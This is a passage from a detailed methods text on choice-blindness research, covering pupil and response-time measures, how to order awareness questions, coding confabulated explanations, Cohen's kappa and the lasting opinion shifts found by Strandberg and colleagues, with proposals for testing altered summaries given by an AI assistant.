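Pupils widen when people are surprised or aroused, and people can't easily suppress this to be polite. Grassi and colleagues therefore recorded pupil size while participants looked at each photograph, before explaining their choice. Pupils were wider for swapped photographs than for untouched ones, even when the person didn't object. The increase was similar for swaps people reported at once and swaps they only picked out later.

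The swaps that people neither reported nor picked out are the best candidates for real blindness. In the photograph experiment, only 16 such trials, from 11 people, had usable recordings. Pupils were slightly wider on these than on untouched trials, but the difference could be due to chance. With faces, pupils clearly widened on these trials too. People may have noticed the swaps and forgotten them by the end, or they may have registered the mismatch without becoming aware of it. Argentine participants reported lower confidence in altered answers they let stand, which could have either explanation.

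The swapped-in picture was always the one the person had liked less, so a third explanation is that their pupils might respond to that difference even if they don't sense a swap. To test this, researchers could sometimes show people the rejected picture and tell them it was the one they rejected.

Pupil size also predicted individual trials poorly. It distinguished swapped photographs from untouched ones 65.5% of the time, and 60.8% of the time for faces. It could not predict whether a person would object to a swap. Grassi and colleagues take this last result as support for their view, since people who noticed a swap should be equally surprised whether or not they say so. But a pupil response unrelated to awareness would give the same result.

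An earlier study from Lund University in Sweden, where Johansson and Hall developed the choice blindness method, suggests the opposite. Pärnamets (2015), in *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, describes 76 people who judged pairs of faces alone at a computer and rejected 59% of the swaps with a button. Their pupils were wider and their responses faster when they rejected a swap than when they accepted one. Pärnamets argues that accepted swaps looked much like untouched trials, as expected if people had missed them. But *Looking at choice blindness*, a 2023 paper by Pärnamets and others, reports that pupils also widened somewhat on accepted swaps, and that people spent longer on them than on untouched faces. As Grassi and colleagues note, the Lund researchers attributed this to mental effort without awareness, but their experiment had no memory test to show whether people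 knew about the swaps.

Response time is the more practical of the two measures for a test with an assistant. Grassi and colleagues had to match the brightness of their pictures and keep people's eyes on the centre of the screen, which is hardly possible while someone reads a chat. Software can easily record how long a person spends on a summary. But people may take a long time because they are doubtful, reading carefully or on the phone, and they may respond quickly because they corrected the summary at once or clicked carelessly. The researcher should therefore compare average times for altered and faithful summaries rather than judge from one person's time whether they noticed.

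### How much blindness is left

Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report (135 of 206), and suggest that ordinary causes such as weak memory, indifference and reluctance to speak up may explain choice blindness. The first experiment is strong evidence that people can notice a swap without reporting it. But the estimate averages two very different results, 83% for the photographs and 29% for faces, the material used in the original experiment. The figure for faces rises to perhaps half after allowing for forgetting.

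The design also made swaps easier to discover than usual. Half of the choices that participants had to explain were altered, and participants objected more often as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swapped photograph when they saw it, but 31 picked it out at the end. By then they had seen seven more swaps and had good reason to reconsider the first. A study that alters one answer per person would give participants far fewer clues.

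Photographs are also quite different from ratings, because two colourful pictures differ in dozens of visible ways, while ratings of 20 and 75 for tradition differ only in a number that the person may never have memorised. Asking people afterwards raised the detection rate by only six percentage points for moral opinions, but by about 46 points for the classroom chairs that Sauerland and colleagues swapped. How often people notice without saying so evidently depends a great deal on the material and on how researchers ask.

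Moore and Haggard raised this objection to the Lund group's work in 2006, and Hall, Johansson and colleagues responded the same year in *Reply to commentary by Moore and Haggard*. Grassi and colleagues cite the reply among works arguing that people's reactions after debriefing make silent noticing unlikely. Vogel and colleagues add that people who miss swaps don't score higher on questionnaires measuring the wish to impress or comply, and that missed swaps can change later preferences for a week or more. Pärnamets points out that participants alone at a computer have nobody to embarrass.

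These are good arguments against politeness as the main explanation. They are less effective against the reasons participants gave Grassi and colleagues, because someone who thinks they pressed the wrong key, or that the wrong picture is part of the task, is not being polite. The lasting changes in preference are harder to explain if people were only playing along, though Grassi and colleagues suggest that some participants knowingly changed their minds. The Lund group does not appear to have published a direct reply to the 2025 experiments.

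For now, the share of alterations that people let pass is best treated as an upper limit on the share they missed. The gap between the two has to be measured separately for each kind of material, and nobody has measured it for summaries of a person's values.

### When the error comes from an assistant

Participants should be more willing to object to a wrong summary from an AI assistant than to one from a researcher in person. They know that AI assistants make mistakes, so if a summary wrongly says that tradition matters a good deal to them, they can conclude that the software garbled their answer, without doubting their own memory or accusing anyone of a trick. They also have less reason to be polite to software.

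The fake Windows error suggests that a visible fault could have a large effect, at least briefly. By the second swap after the interruption, the difference between the groups was no longer clear. A general warning may have much less effect. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* warned people in an eyewitness experiment that the procedure might contain errors. This made detection faster but not more frequent. A line under the chat window saying the assistant can make mistakes might be just as ineffective, particularly for users who have seen it hundreds of times.

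Expecting mistakes can also make people less likely to correct them. Someone who thinks that summaries are always a bit off may see the wrong sentence about tradition, decide that it doesn't matter, and click "yes". Nine of Wu's participants never objected to a swapped text but could describe the swap afterwards, so some of them may have done the same. A researcher could give half the participants a reason to correct the summary by telling them that the assistant will use it in a later task, such as planning a holiday or drafting a dating profile. If more people in that half correct the error, but equally many in both halves say afterwards that they saw it, then being told about the later task made people more willing to correct the error without affecting whether they noticed it.

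Blaming the software also makes it harder to define noticing. A participant who writes "the AI got this wrong" has noticed that the summary doesn't match their answer, which is what the test measures. Someone who, like Chloe, blames a wrongly ticked box has also noticed a mismatch but has accepted the summary as a true record of what they ticked. These responses should have separate codes, because only the first participant still trusts their own memory over the assistant.

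### Which questions to ask, and in what order

Each question gives something away, so the least revealing should come first. All groups should answer the same questions, including people who received a faithful summary, since their answers provide the false alarms. For the test with an altered tradition rating, the order could be:

1. **During the chat**, the software records corrections, response times and any use of the link to the earlier answers. Coders who don't know which summaries are altered mark any sign of doubt in what people write.
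2. **The fresh questionnaire** comes next, before any question about errors, because a person who has just learned of an alteration may change their ratings in response.
3. **An open question** follows: "How did you find the conversation with the assistant? Is there anything we should improve?"
4. **A general question** asks, "Did anything in the summary seem wrong to you? If so, what?"
5. **A question about both possibilities** explains that some people received an accurate summary and others received one with a changed answer, and asks which the participant received. Unlike in the Singapore experiment, both groups really exist.
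6. **A forced choice** shows the five sentences of the summary and asks which one is most likely to be wrong, even if the participant has to guess. Guessing at random would give the right answer 20% of the time.
7. **Questions about timing and reasons** go to anyone who has reported an error: "When did you first think so: while reading the summary, later on, or only now?" and "What did you think had happened?" Those who let it stand also say why. The options should include a mistake by the assistant, a mistake of their own, a change of mind, a belief that it was part of the study, and not thinking it worth correcting.

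People should answer on a screen, one page at a time, without being able to go back. Otherwise they may change an answer like "nothing seemed wrong" after reading the next question.

The forced choice needs a further comparison, because people can work out the answer from what they know about themselves. Someone who cares little for tradition will suspect a sentence saying they value it, even if they never noticed it in the chat. To measure how often this happens, the group that received no summary reads the altered one for the first time at the end and chooses the sentence most likely to be wrong. If 65% of them pick the tradition sentence, compared with 70% of the people who saw it in the chat, the forced choice provides almost no evidence of whether people noticed the change at the time.

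If a study has a second questionnaire a week later, asking about errors on the first day could affect the later ratings, but waiting a week gives people time to forget what they noticed. Researchers can solve this by randomly assigning some participants to answer the awareness questions on the first day and finish there, while the rest answer them at the end of the study. The first group gives a better estimate of how many people noticed, and the second group's later ratings measure whether the effect persists.

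The results should report each stage separately rather than combine them into one "detection rate". A correction during the chat is a concurrent report. If someone first mentions an error at step 4 and says they saw it while reading, that is probably covert detection. Someone who identifies the right sentence only at step 6, and says they noticed it "only now", should count as having missed it.

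## Analysing the reasons people give for answers they did not give

A researcher can rarely check someone's explanation of an ordinary answer. A person who rated tradition at 75 may say that family rituals keep them grounded. That could be why they chose 75, or it could be a sensible thought that came to them when the researcher asked. But if the person actually answered 20 and is asked to explain a 75, nothing they say can be the reason they chose 75.

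Ben may well find family rituals grounding, as he said when explaining his altered profile, but he is wrong to offer this as the reason for an answer he didn't give. Someone analysing such explanations therefore has to judge whether the reason could have produced the person's original answer, not whether the reason is true.

### The stockings and their critics

Earlier research had no such check on individuals. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known example, a study presented as a consumer survey. In it, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

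Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people pick a cause that seems plausible, which is sometimes the right one. In another of their studies, students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read it said it added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have much the same effect as the readers reported, which is what we would expect if both groups were relying on common sense about what makes a story sad.

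In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also criticised the statistical tests in several of the studies. When they reanalysed one related experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the data do not support the claim once demand characteristics, which are cues about how a participant is expected to respond, are taken into account. For example, a shopper might deny choosing stockings for their position only because the idea sounds foolish.

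The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. For example, Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers choosing between the stockings may hold off deciding until they have seen the later items. A shopper who did this could correctly report that the last pair had struck them as the best, but could not learn by introspection that the same pair would have impressed them less if it had been on the left.

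These objections leave a more modest finding, that people can confidently explain a choice without mentioning an influence that appears when researchers compare many choices. The stocking experiment can't identify which people were wrong about their reasons, because about a quarter would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had no effect.

### Whether invented reasons sound different

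If people make up reasons after a swap, those reasons might be vaguer or more hesitant than reasons for a real choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for such differences in a new set of explanations. Eighty people saw 15 pairs of faces for four seconds each and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing the detected swaps and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped choices.

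In one condition, the experimenter only asked for reasons, and the explanations averaged 20 words. In the other, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked what else the person had thought of, which raised the average to 97. The researchers compared more than 30 features of the explanations, including pauses, laughter, nouns, positive and negative adjectives, variety of vocabulary, and hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think". They also counted first-person pronouns, which liars had used less often in earlier research.

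Only two differences passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, both in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of those about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. The results table contains about 50 comparisons, so chance alone would produce two or three such differences. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the 2005 experiment, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A further analysis, which compared the explanations' meanings by computer, gave a similar result. The word counts were sensitive enough to detect other differences, since they revealed more than 20 between men's and women's explanations.

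Johansson and colleagues suggest that reasons for real choices may also contain a good deal of confabulation. The similar wording of reasons for real and swapped choices is weak evidence for this. As they point out, even software tuned to detect lies from wording is right only 60–65% of the time, although lying and speaking honestly are different processes. Some participants may also have repeated their original reasons while holding the wrong picture, which would make the two sets of reasons similar without any confabulation. The researchers think this can't be the whole explanation, because some reasons, like the remark about earrings, fitted only the swapped-in face.

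Whatever the explanation, to identify confabulation a researcher has to compare the content of the person's reasons with both the original answer and the altered one. They can't identify it from an uncertain tone or a lack of detail.

### Recalling the choice before seeing the result

People who miss a swap may still remember their choice well enough to notice the swap under other conditions. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the faces experiment with 30 students. Each student was to explain three swapped choices. For two of them, the experimenter handed over the picture and asked why the student had chosen it, as in the original experiment. For the third, the experimenter put the picture face down and interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

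The interviewer asked students to mentally return to the moment they first saw the two faces and describe, step by step, what they had done. The interviewer repeatedly brought them back to that moment, using questions that suggested no content, such as "What happens after this?", and never asking "why". Students described details such as zooming in on a mouth, or laying one remembered face over the other like tracing paper.

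| | After the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped trials | 25 | 48 |
| Noticed on seeing the picture | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Readily identified around the time the researchers revealed the trick | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Weaker signs afterwards | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| All forms of detection | 20 (80%) | 16 (33%) |

The trial counts vary slightly within the paper, which could change the totals by a few percentage points. More importantly, the 80% includes some people who said they had noticed nothing but later picked out the right picture. Leaving out all the weaker signs gives 68% with the interview and 19% without it, so the difference doesn't depend on those signs.

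Participants could also identify the choice more easily afterwards if they had been interviewed about it, because a long interview makes one picture stand out. One student could point to it as the time "when you asked me a lot of questions". The rates measured when participants first saw the picture avoid this problem, and they still differ by a factor of three.

Every interview was about a swapped picture, so there is no way to know how many students would have doubted the right picture after half an hour of questions about it. The interviewer also knew which pictures were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this mattered little because they could check in the transcripts that the interviewer had not suggested anything about the faces. But a transcript would not show a tone of voice or an expectant look.

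Even so, the result is good evidence that many people who miss a swap still have some memory of their choice. Petitmengin and colleagues think that people asked "why" just comment on the picture in front of them, while the interview makes them consult their memory first. Their further conclusion, that the students reliably described how they chose, goes beyond the evidence, because someone can remember a face well enough to spot the wrong one and still be mistaken about why they preferred it.

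An assistant could apply the same idea by asking people to recall their answers before showing them a summary, for example, "Before I summarise your answers, what do you remember saying about tradition?" Someone who has just written "not much, I think I put it low" should be more likely to notice if the summary contradicts that. But one typed question is far less than a 17-minute interview, and its effect is unknown. A researcher could test it by randomly assigning people to answer the question or not, and showing both groups altered and faithful summaries. Responses to the faithful summaries would show whether the question also makes people doubt accurate ones.

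The content of the questions matters as much as their timing. If an assistant asks about family holidays, wedding customs and a grandmother's recipes, then proposes that tradition matters a good deal to the user, it has directed the user's attention to evidence for that description. Petitmengin and colleagues took care to avoid such questions, so their result is no reason to expect people to resist a description proposed after questions like these.

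### A scheme for coding explanations

In the test with an assistant, coders can sort what people write about the altered tradition rating into four categories. The first three follow Wu's categories for swapped texts, and the fourth includes hesitation as well as outright objections. The replies below are invented.

| Reply | Code | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We have the same big dinner every New Year, and I'd hate to lose it." | Altered | It supports a high rating only |
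| "I'd rather work things out for myself than copy my grandparents." | Original | It supports a low rating only |
| "It mostly comes down to how you were brought up." | Generic | It could accompany either rating |
| "A good deal? I thought I'd put that quite low." | Doubtful | It questions the summary |

Some replies will need two codes. Elif began to defend the altered profile and then corrected it, so that reply would be coded both "altered" and "doubtful". If coders recorded only the correction, they would lose the justification that came before it.

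Coders should not know which answer the person gave. They can see two statements, "tradition matters little" and "tradition matters a good deal", in random order, and decide which one the reply supports. Software then labels their decision "altered" or "original". Some replies will reveal the alteration anyway, as the fourth one nearly does, but most will not.

Researchers also need to code replies to faithful summaries. Someone can care little for tradition in general and still love a New Year dinner, so a few people will say something in favour of tradition even after reading an accurate summary. If, among people who rated tradition low, 30% give reasons for valuing it after an altered summary and 8% do so after a faithful one, the alteration accounts for about 22 percentage points. Without the 8% figure, the researcher would mistake ordinary mixed feelings for confabulation.

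### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the replies independently. Suppose they each code 100 replies, giving one main code to each:

| | Coder 2: altered | Original | Generic | Doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: altered** | 24 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| **Original** | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| **Generic** | 6 | 2 | 31 | 1 | 40 |
| **Doubtful** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
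| **Total** | 31 | 15 | 40 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on the 80 replies along the diagonal. Some of that agreement would occur even if they assigned codes at random in these proportions. Coder 1 uses "altered" for 30% of replies and coder 2 for 31%, so they would both use it for 0.30 × 0.31, or 9.3%, by chance. Adding the same calculation for the other codes gives 29.65%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

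κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.2965) / (1 − 0.2965) = 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often regard 0.72 as acceptable, but 11 of the 20 disagreements are between "altered" and "generic", the distinction that matters most for confabulation. Both coders chose "altered" for 24 replies, and at least one did for 37. The researcher should report this range as well as kappa, and clarify the rule for generic replies before coding the rest.

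Kappa has to be calculated from the codes that raters assigned before discussing them. Discussion is a sensible way to reach a final code, but the final codes don't show how difficult the decisions were. In the 2006 study of wording, the raters settled their few disagreements by discussion, and Johansson and colleagues describe the initial agreement as very high without giving a figure.

### Sincere reasons and polite ones

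The most serious mistake is to count every "altered" reply as confabulation. Some people may knowingly defend a summary they think is wrong, to be helpful or because it amuses them. In the photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues, eight people said they had done this with pictures they hadn't chosen.

Responses to the neutral request to "say a little about how you see tradition" are also ambiguous, because a person may be describing their current thoughts without meaning to explain an earlier answer.

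A question at the end can help to separate these cases. After the fresh questionnaire and the general questions about errors, the researcher shows people what they wrote and asks, "What were you doing when you wrote this?" The options could be:

- explaining an answer I believed I had given
- giving a reason although I thought the summary was wrong
- describing how I see tradition, without thinking about my earlier answer
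- I'm not sure

Suppose 40 people gave "altered" replies, and 22 of them chose the first option, eight the second, seven the third and three the last. The best count of confabulations is then 22, with the three unsure people reported separately.

These answers can also be wrong. Someone who noticed the error may have forgotten it by the end, and someone who missed it may claim, to avoid looking foolish, that they were playing along. A report of the error is more convincing if the person makes it before learning about the alteration. Petitmengin and colleagues graded their participants similarly, ranking immediate, specific identifications above later guesses.

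A person's surprise at learning of the swap can also help researchers interpret that person's explanation. In their 2006 reply to Moore and Haggard, Johansson and colleagues reported that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were "utterly surprised" to learn of the swaps. To use surprise this way, researchers need to record each person's reaction alongside their explanation.

### Using a language model as the coder

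A language model may treat generic replies as agreement with the summary people have just read and code them as "altered". The researcher should therefore give it the same two unlabelled statements as the human coders. The researcher can also run every reply twice, reversing the order of the statements the second time. If the code changes, the model is responding to the order, and a person should code that reply.

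The researcher should write the instructions using one set of human-coded replies, test them on another, and then keep the model version and instructions fixed. The researcher should report errors for each code, because a model that codes the common generic replies well can have high overall agreement while missing most of the doubtful ones. Mistakes are easier to find if the model copies out the words that support its code, and software can check that those words appear in the reply.

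Known error rates can then correct the final estimate. Suppose the model labels 30% of replies "altered". In the test, it found 85% of the replies that human coders had labelled "altered" and wrongly applied the label to 10% of the others. If *x* is the share that human coders would have labelled "altered", then:

0.30 = 0.85*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)

This gives a corrected share, *x*, of about 27%. The researcher should measure the error rates separately for altered and faithful summaries. If the model wrongly applies the label more often after altered summaries, the groups will appear to differ even when people's explanations are the same.

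## Measuring whether people keep the altered answer, and for how long

Ben defended his altered profile by saying that family rituals keep him grounded. To find out whether he now values tradition more, a researcher has to ask him again without showing him the profile, once on the same day to measure adoption and once later to measure persistence.

Few experiments have measured both whether people keep the altered answer and how long they keep it. The Swedish election study recorded voting intentions straight after the alterations, and the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

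### An experiment with two follow-ups

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) followed people for a week. In the first of two experiments, 140 people at Lund University used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return control of Sweden's schools to the state. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

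The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of the four across the midpoint, to a random position between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85 on the 100-point scale. Participants read each statement aloud and said where their answer was and what it meant. Half of them, assigned at random, also had to explain their answers. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a "change" button.

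Participants let 51.6% of the 277 alterations stand. A few minutes later they filled in a paper questionnaire that repeated the four statements among others, and about a week later they filled in another. The researchers revealed the alterations only after the second questionnaire.

The researchers measured how many millimetres each later answer had shifted towards the opposite side of a 100 mm line, so that they could combine answers moved up with answers moved down. Someone who rated tradition at 20, saw a 75 and later marked 35 would have shifted by 15 mm. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people, who let 49.6% of 464 alterations stand.

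| Difference in shift | Experiment 1, within minutes | Experiment 1, after a week | Replication, within minutes | Replication, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers compared with untouched ones | 12.8 mm | 4.6 mm | 12.1 mm | 7.3 mm |
| Accepted alterations compared with corrected ones | 21.6 mm | 13.3 mm | 20.9 mm | 13.8 mm |

In the first experiment, untouched answers shifted by only 1.1 mm within minutes and 2.3 mm after a week, while altered answers shifted by 13.9 mm and then 6.9 mm. Subtracting the shift in untouched answers leaves 12.8 mm of adoption within minutes and 4.6 mm after a week. Just over a third of the adoption therefore remained after a week, compared with 60% in the replication, though this difference may be due to chance alone.

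An average shift of a few millimetres can include complete reversals. In the first experiment, 73% of accepted alterations led to an answer on the other side of the midpoint within minutes, and 41% still did a week later. Including the alterations that people corrected, about 26% of altered answers were on the other side after a week, compared with 12% of unaltered ones. In the replication, the figures were about 27% and 17%.

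### Why accepted alterations can exaggerate the effect

The comparison between accepted and corrected alterations gives much larger numbers. Some of the difference is expected, because people who correct an answer have little reason to move towards the wrong one, and including them dilutes the average. But participants decided which alterations to accept, so this comparison is not randomized, even though the software chose at random which answers to alter.

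People were initially less confident in the answers whose alteration they later accepted than in those they corrected. Their average initial confidence was 56 out of 100 versus 70 in the first experiment, and 58 versus 77 in the replication. In the replication, people who accepted more alterations also tended to do worse on three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. An answer that someone is unsure of may drift over a week even if nobody alters it, and that drift would look like an effect of acceptance in the comparison.

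The untouched answers show how much this could matter. If all their drift after a week came from the kind of answer that people accept when it is altered, which made up about half of the total, those answers would have drifted by about 4.5 mm without being altered. That would be enough to explain a third of the 13.3 mm.

A fairer estimate starts from the random comparison and divides it by the share of alterations that people accepted:

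effect on accepted answers = (shift of altered answers − shift of untouched answers) / share accepted

For the first experiment, after a week, this gives 4.6 / 0.516, or 8.9 mm instead of 13.3 mm. For the replication it gives 7.3 / 0.496, or 14.7 mm, slightly more than the 13.8 mm from the direct comparison. So the exaggeration appears only in the first experiment. The formula assumes that an alteration has no effect on people who correct it, which is only approximately true.

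This division does not show that people adopted the answer because they missed the alteration. Someone might see the 75 for tradition, decide after some thought that it is right, and let it stand, in which case the change of mind caused the acceptance. Strandberg and colleagues found that initial confidence did little to predict how far people later moved, but that doesn't rule this out.

### What random alteration rules out

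Regression to the mean also tends to move ratings in the direction of an alteration. Any single rating depends partly on a person's usual view and partly on chance, such as their mood or a careless mark. Chance is more likely to have affected extreme ratings than others, so the next rating is usually closer to the middle. A person whose ratings of tradition are usually around 30 might mark 20 today and 30 next week. If a researcher had changed the 20 to a 75, the rise to 30 would look like adoption of the altered answer.

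When software picks the altered answers at random, the untouched answers regress just as much. Subtracting their shift removes the problem.

Older research on choice and preference shows the risk of omitting such a comparison. In a design from 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, which psychologists took as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the ratings could move apart this way even if preferences never changed, because a choice reveals which item the person already preferred.

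They illustrate the problem with three pieces of fruit. A child seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, and picks the apple over the banana. The child then chooses between the banana and the cherry. If most children now pick the cherry, it is tempting to conclude that rejecting the banana made them like it less. But suppose that each child has slight, fixed preferences. There are six possible orders, and picking the apple over the banana leaves three:

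- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry beats the banana in two of the three orders. If the orders are equally common, only a third of the children should pick the banana, even if none has changed their mind. In an experiment with four-year-olds choosing between stickers, 37% picked the option they had already rejected. The researchers had compared this with 50% and concluded that preferences had changed.

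Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 people, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Everyone also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half after the first ranking and half after the second. Among people who chose after the first ranking, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one in the second ranking. Among those who chose after the second, the print they later chose still gained 1.75 places, which the choice can't have caused. In a second experiment, with 100 people, the gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so choosing may have had some effect of its own.

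Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the older design would always produce a false effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof was wrong. In their counterexample, preferences are fixed but the two ratings move closer together. If two items start far apart, chance has probably exaggerated the gap, and regression to the mean then narrows it. They still consider the design flawed because it can produce a false effect, and they recommend assigning the "chosen" and "rejected" items at random. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, conducted a meta-analysis of studies without the flaw and concluded that choices do change preferences.

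A choice blindness experiment can assign the apparent choice at random. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between pairs of faces and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped using the usual card trick. The researchers ignored which face people had actually chosen and grouped the trials by whether the experimenter had handed over the left or the right face. Because the swaps were random, people's existing preferences should have been about the same in both groups. At the end of the session, people rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the left face 0.9 points higher than the right one when they had been handed the left, and 0.1 points lower when they had been handed the right.

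Altering answers at random prevents bias only in the comparison between altered and untouched answers. Comparing accepted alterations with corrected ones brings back a version of the problem that Chen and Risen identified, because whether people accept or correct an alteration partly reflects the opinion they already held.

### Whether arguing for an answer makes it stick

The same difficulty affects the best-known finding of the 2018 experiments, that people change their minds more if they argue for the altered answer. When people accepted an alteration, those who had to explain their answer shifted further within minutes than those who only confirmed it, by 9.8 mm in the first experiment and 11.9 mm in the replication. After a week, the combined estimates of the shift were about 20 mm for people who had explained their answers and 10 mm for those who had not.

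The researchers decided at random who had to argue, so the fairest comparison includes every altered answer. In that comparison, arguing added only 3.0 mm in the first experiment and 3.4 mm in the replication, and either difference could be due to chance.

These results are compatible because people who had to argue also corrected more alterations: 53.3% against 43.6% in the first experiment, and 55.6% against 45.7% in the replication. The averages for the first experiment, within minutes, work out as follows:

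| Group | Accepted | Corrected | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed their answers | 56.4% of alterations, shift of 19.6 mm | 43.6%, shift of 2.9 mm | 12.3 mm |
| Also argued for them | 46.7% of alterations, shift of 29.4 mm | 53.3%, shift of 3.1 mm | 15.4 mm |

Arguing for an answer may help some people catch the error and draw others further in, or it may only help people catch it. If having to explain an answer leads people with firm opinions to notice the alteration, the altered answers that are still accepted will be on questions where opinions were weaker, and those opinions would have shifted further even without the arguing. Arguing may not help people notice at all, because once the researchers allowed for how strong and confident the original answers were, the difference in corrections could have been due to chance.

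A researcher could settle this by changing the order. Participants would first approve or correct the summary, and software would then randomly pick half of them to explain their answers. That way, being asked to explain could not affect who approved the summary. Some people would still notice the error while explaining, and the researcher should keep them in their group for the analysis.

In the replication, the experimenter also timed the explanations, which took 93 seconds on average. People who talked longer shifted further when they corrected the alteration, by 4.4 mm for roughly every 39 extra seconds, but not when they accepted it. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that those who corrected it had begun to argue for the altered answer before correcting it, as Elif did. They base this on informal observation, and another possible explanation is that people with looser opinions both take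 longer and shift further.

### Why other experiments found less

Two experiments with faces seem to contradict the lasting shifts in political opinions. In the Singapore study, Taya and colleagues had 32 people rate every face about six minutes after choosing. People rated the face they had really chosen higher than the one they had rejected, by 0.91 standard deviations when they had explained an untouched choice and by 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again online, the gaps were 0.58 and 0.55, so the effect of the swaps had disappeared.

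That follow-up took place after 9 to 29 days, with an average of 16, although Strandberg and colleagues describe it as a week later. It also had only 25 participants, so it could easily have missed the effect if a third of it had remained, as in the first Lund experiment.

The Singapore study also included choices that participants never saw again or explained. The gap for these choices was 0.68 on the first day. Explaining a real choice therefore seems to have strengthened people's preference for it, which accounts for nearly half of the difference between untouched and swapped choices. A faithful summary from an assistant might reinforce people's answers in the same way. A researcher needs the group that receives no summary in order to separate this effect from the effect of an altered summary.

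The other experiment asked people to remember their original answers. In Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces, from 1 to 10. The researchers moved three of each person's ratings by three points and asked for reasons. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 alterations (about 41%), although the abstract gives 41% as the share they missed. After filling in personality questionnaires, they learned that some ratings had been altered, but not which ones, and tried to recall their original ratings.

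Participants recalled their original rating exactly in 46% of cases, whether or not it had been altered, and gave the altered rating in only 2.7% of altered trials. Recall was not clearly worse among people who had missed an alteration than among those who had noticed it.

An exact match is a strict standard for adoption, so finding few of them doesn't rule out a partial shift. When a rating had been altered, the rating people recalled differed from their original by 0.53 points on average, compared with 0.27 for unaltered ratings, and it tended to move in the direction of the alteration. The extra 0.26 points is about a tenth of the three points by which the researchers had moved the ratings. In the first Lund experiment, the alterations moved answers by roughly 48 mm on average, and people's later answers shifted 12.8 mm in the same direction, about a quarter as far. Both experiments found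 a partial shift, though it was smaller when people knew about the alterations and were trying to recall their original ratings.

| Study | What the researchers altered | Delay | What they asked later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strandberg and colleagues | Opinions on policies | Minutes, then about a week | How far do you agree? | Shift of 12–13 mm, then 5–7 mm |
| Johansson and colleagues | Choices between faces | Same session | Which face do you prefer? | Original choice repeated in 57% of swapped pairs, 93% of untouched ones |
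| Taya and colleagues | Choices between faces | About six minutes, then 16 days on average | How attractive is this face? | Clear effect, then none |
| Sagana and colleagues | Ratings of faces | Same session | What rating did you give? | 2.7% gave the altered rating; small drift |

The wording of the follow-up question probably matters most. When asked "What did you answer?", people try to recall an event they may remember well, particularly after a warning that the record is unreliable. They can answer "How far do you agree?" using whatever comes to mind, including the altered answer and the reasons they gave for it. Someone may correctly remember rating tradition at 20 and still rate it at 40 today.

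The kind of material people judged could explain why one effect lasted a week and the other was gone after about two. A person rating a face again can look at the picture and judge it afresh, without relying on an earlier answer. A statement about schools or tradition gives them much less to look at, so they have to rely more on what they remember thinking. But nobody has compared faces and opinions over the same delay, and the longer wait in Singapore could explain the difference by itself.

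The order in which participants rated the faces could have contributed to the large effect on repeated choices in the table. Taya and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier face studies rated both faces straight after the swap, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen. If people tend to rate the first face higher to save effort, that rating could influence what they say later. However, Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment without any ratings, in which 20 people repeated their original choice in 62% of swapped pairs and 83% of untouched ones, a difference that rating order can't explain.

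### Three explanations and how to separate them

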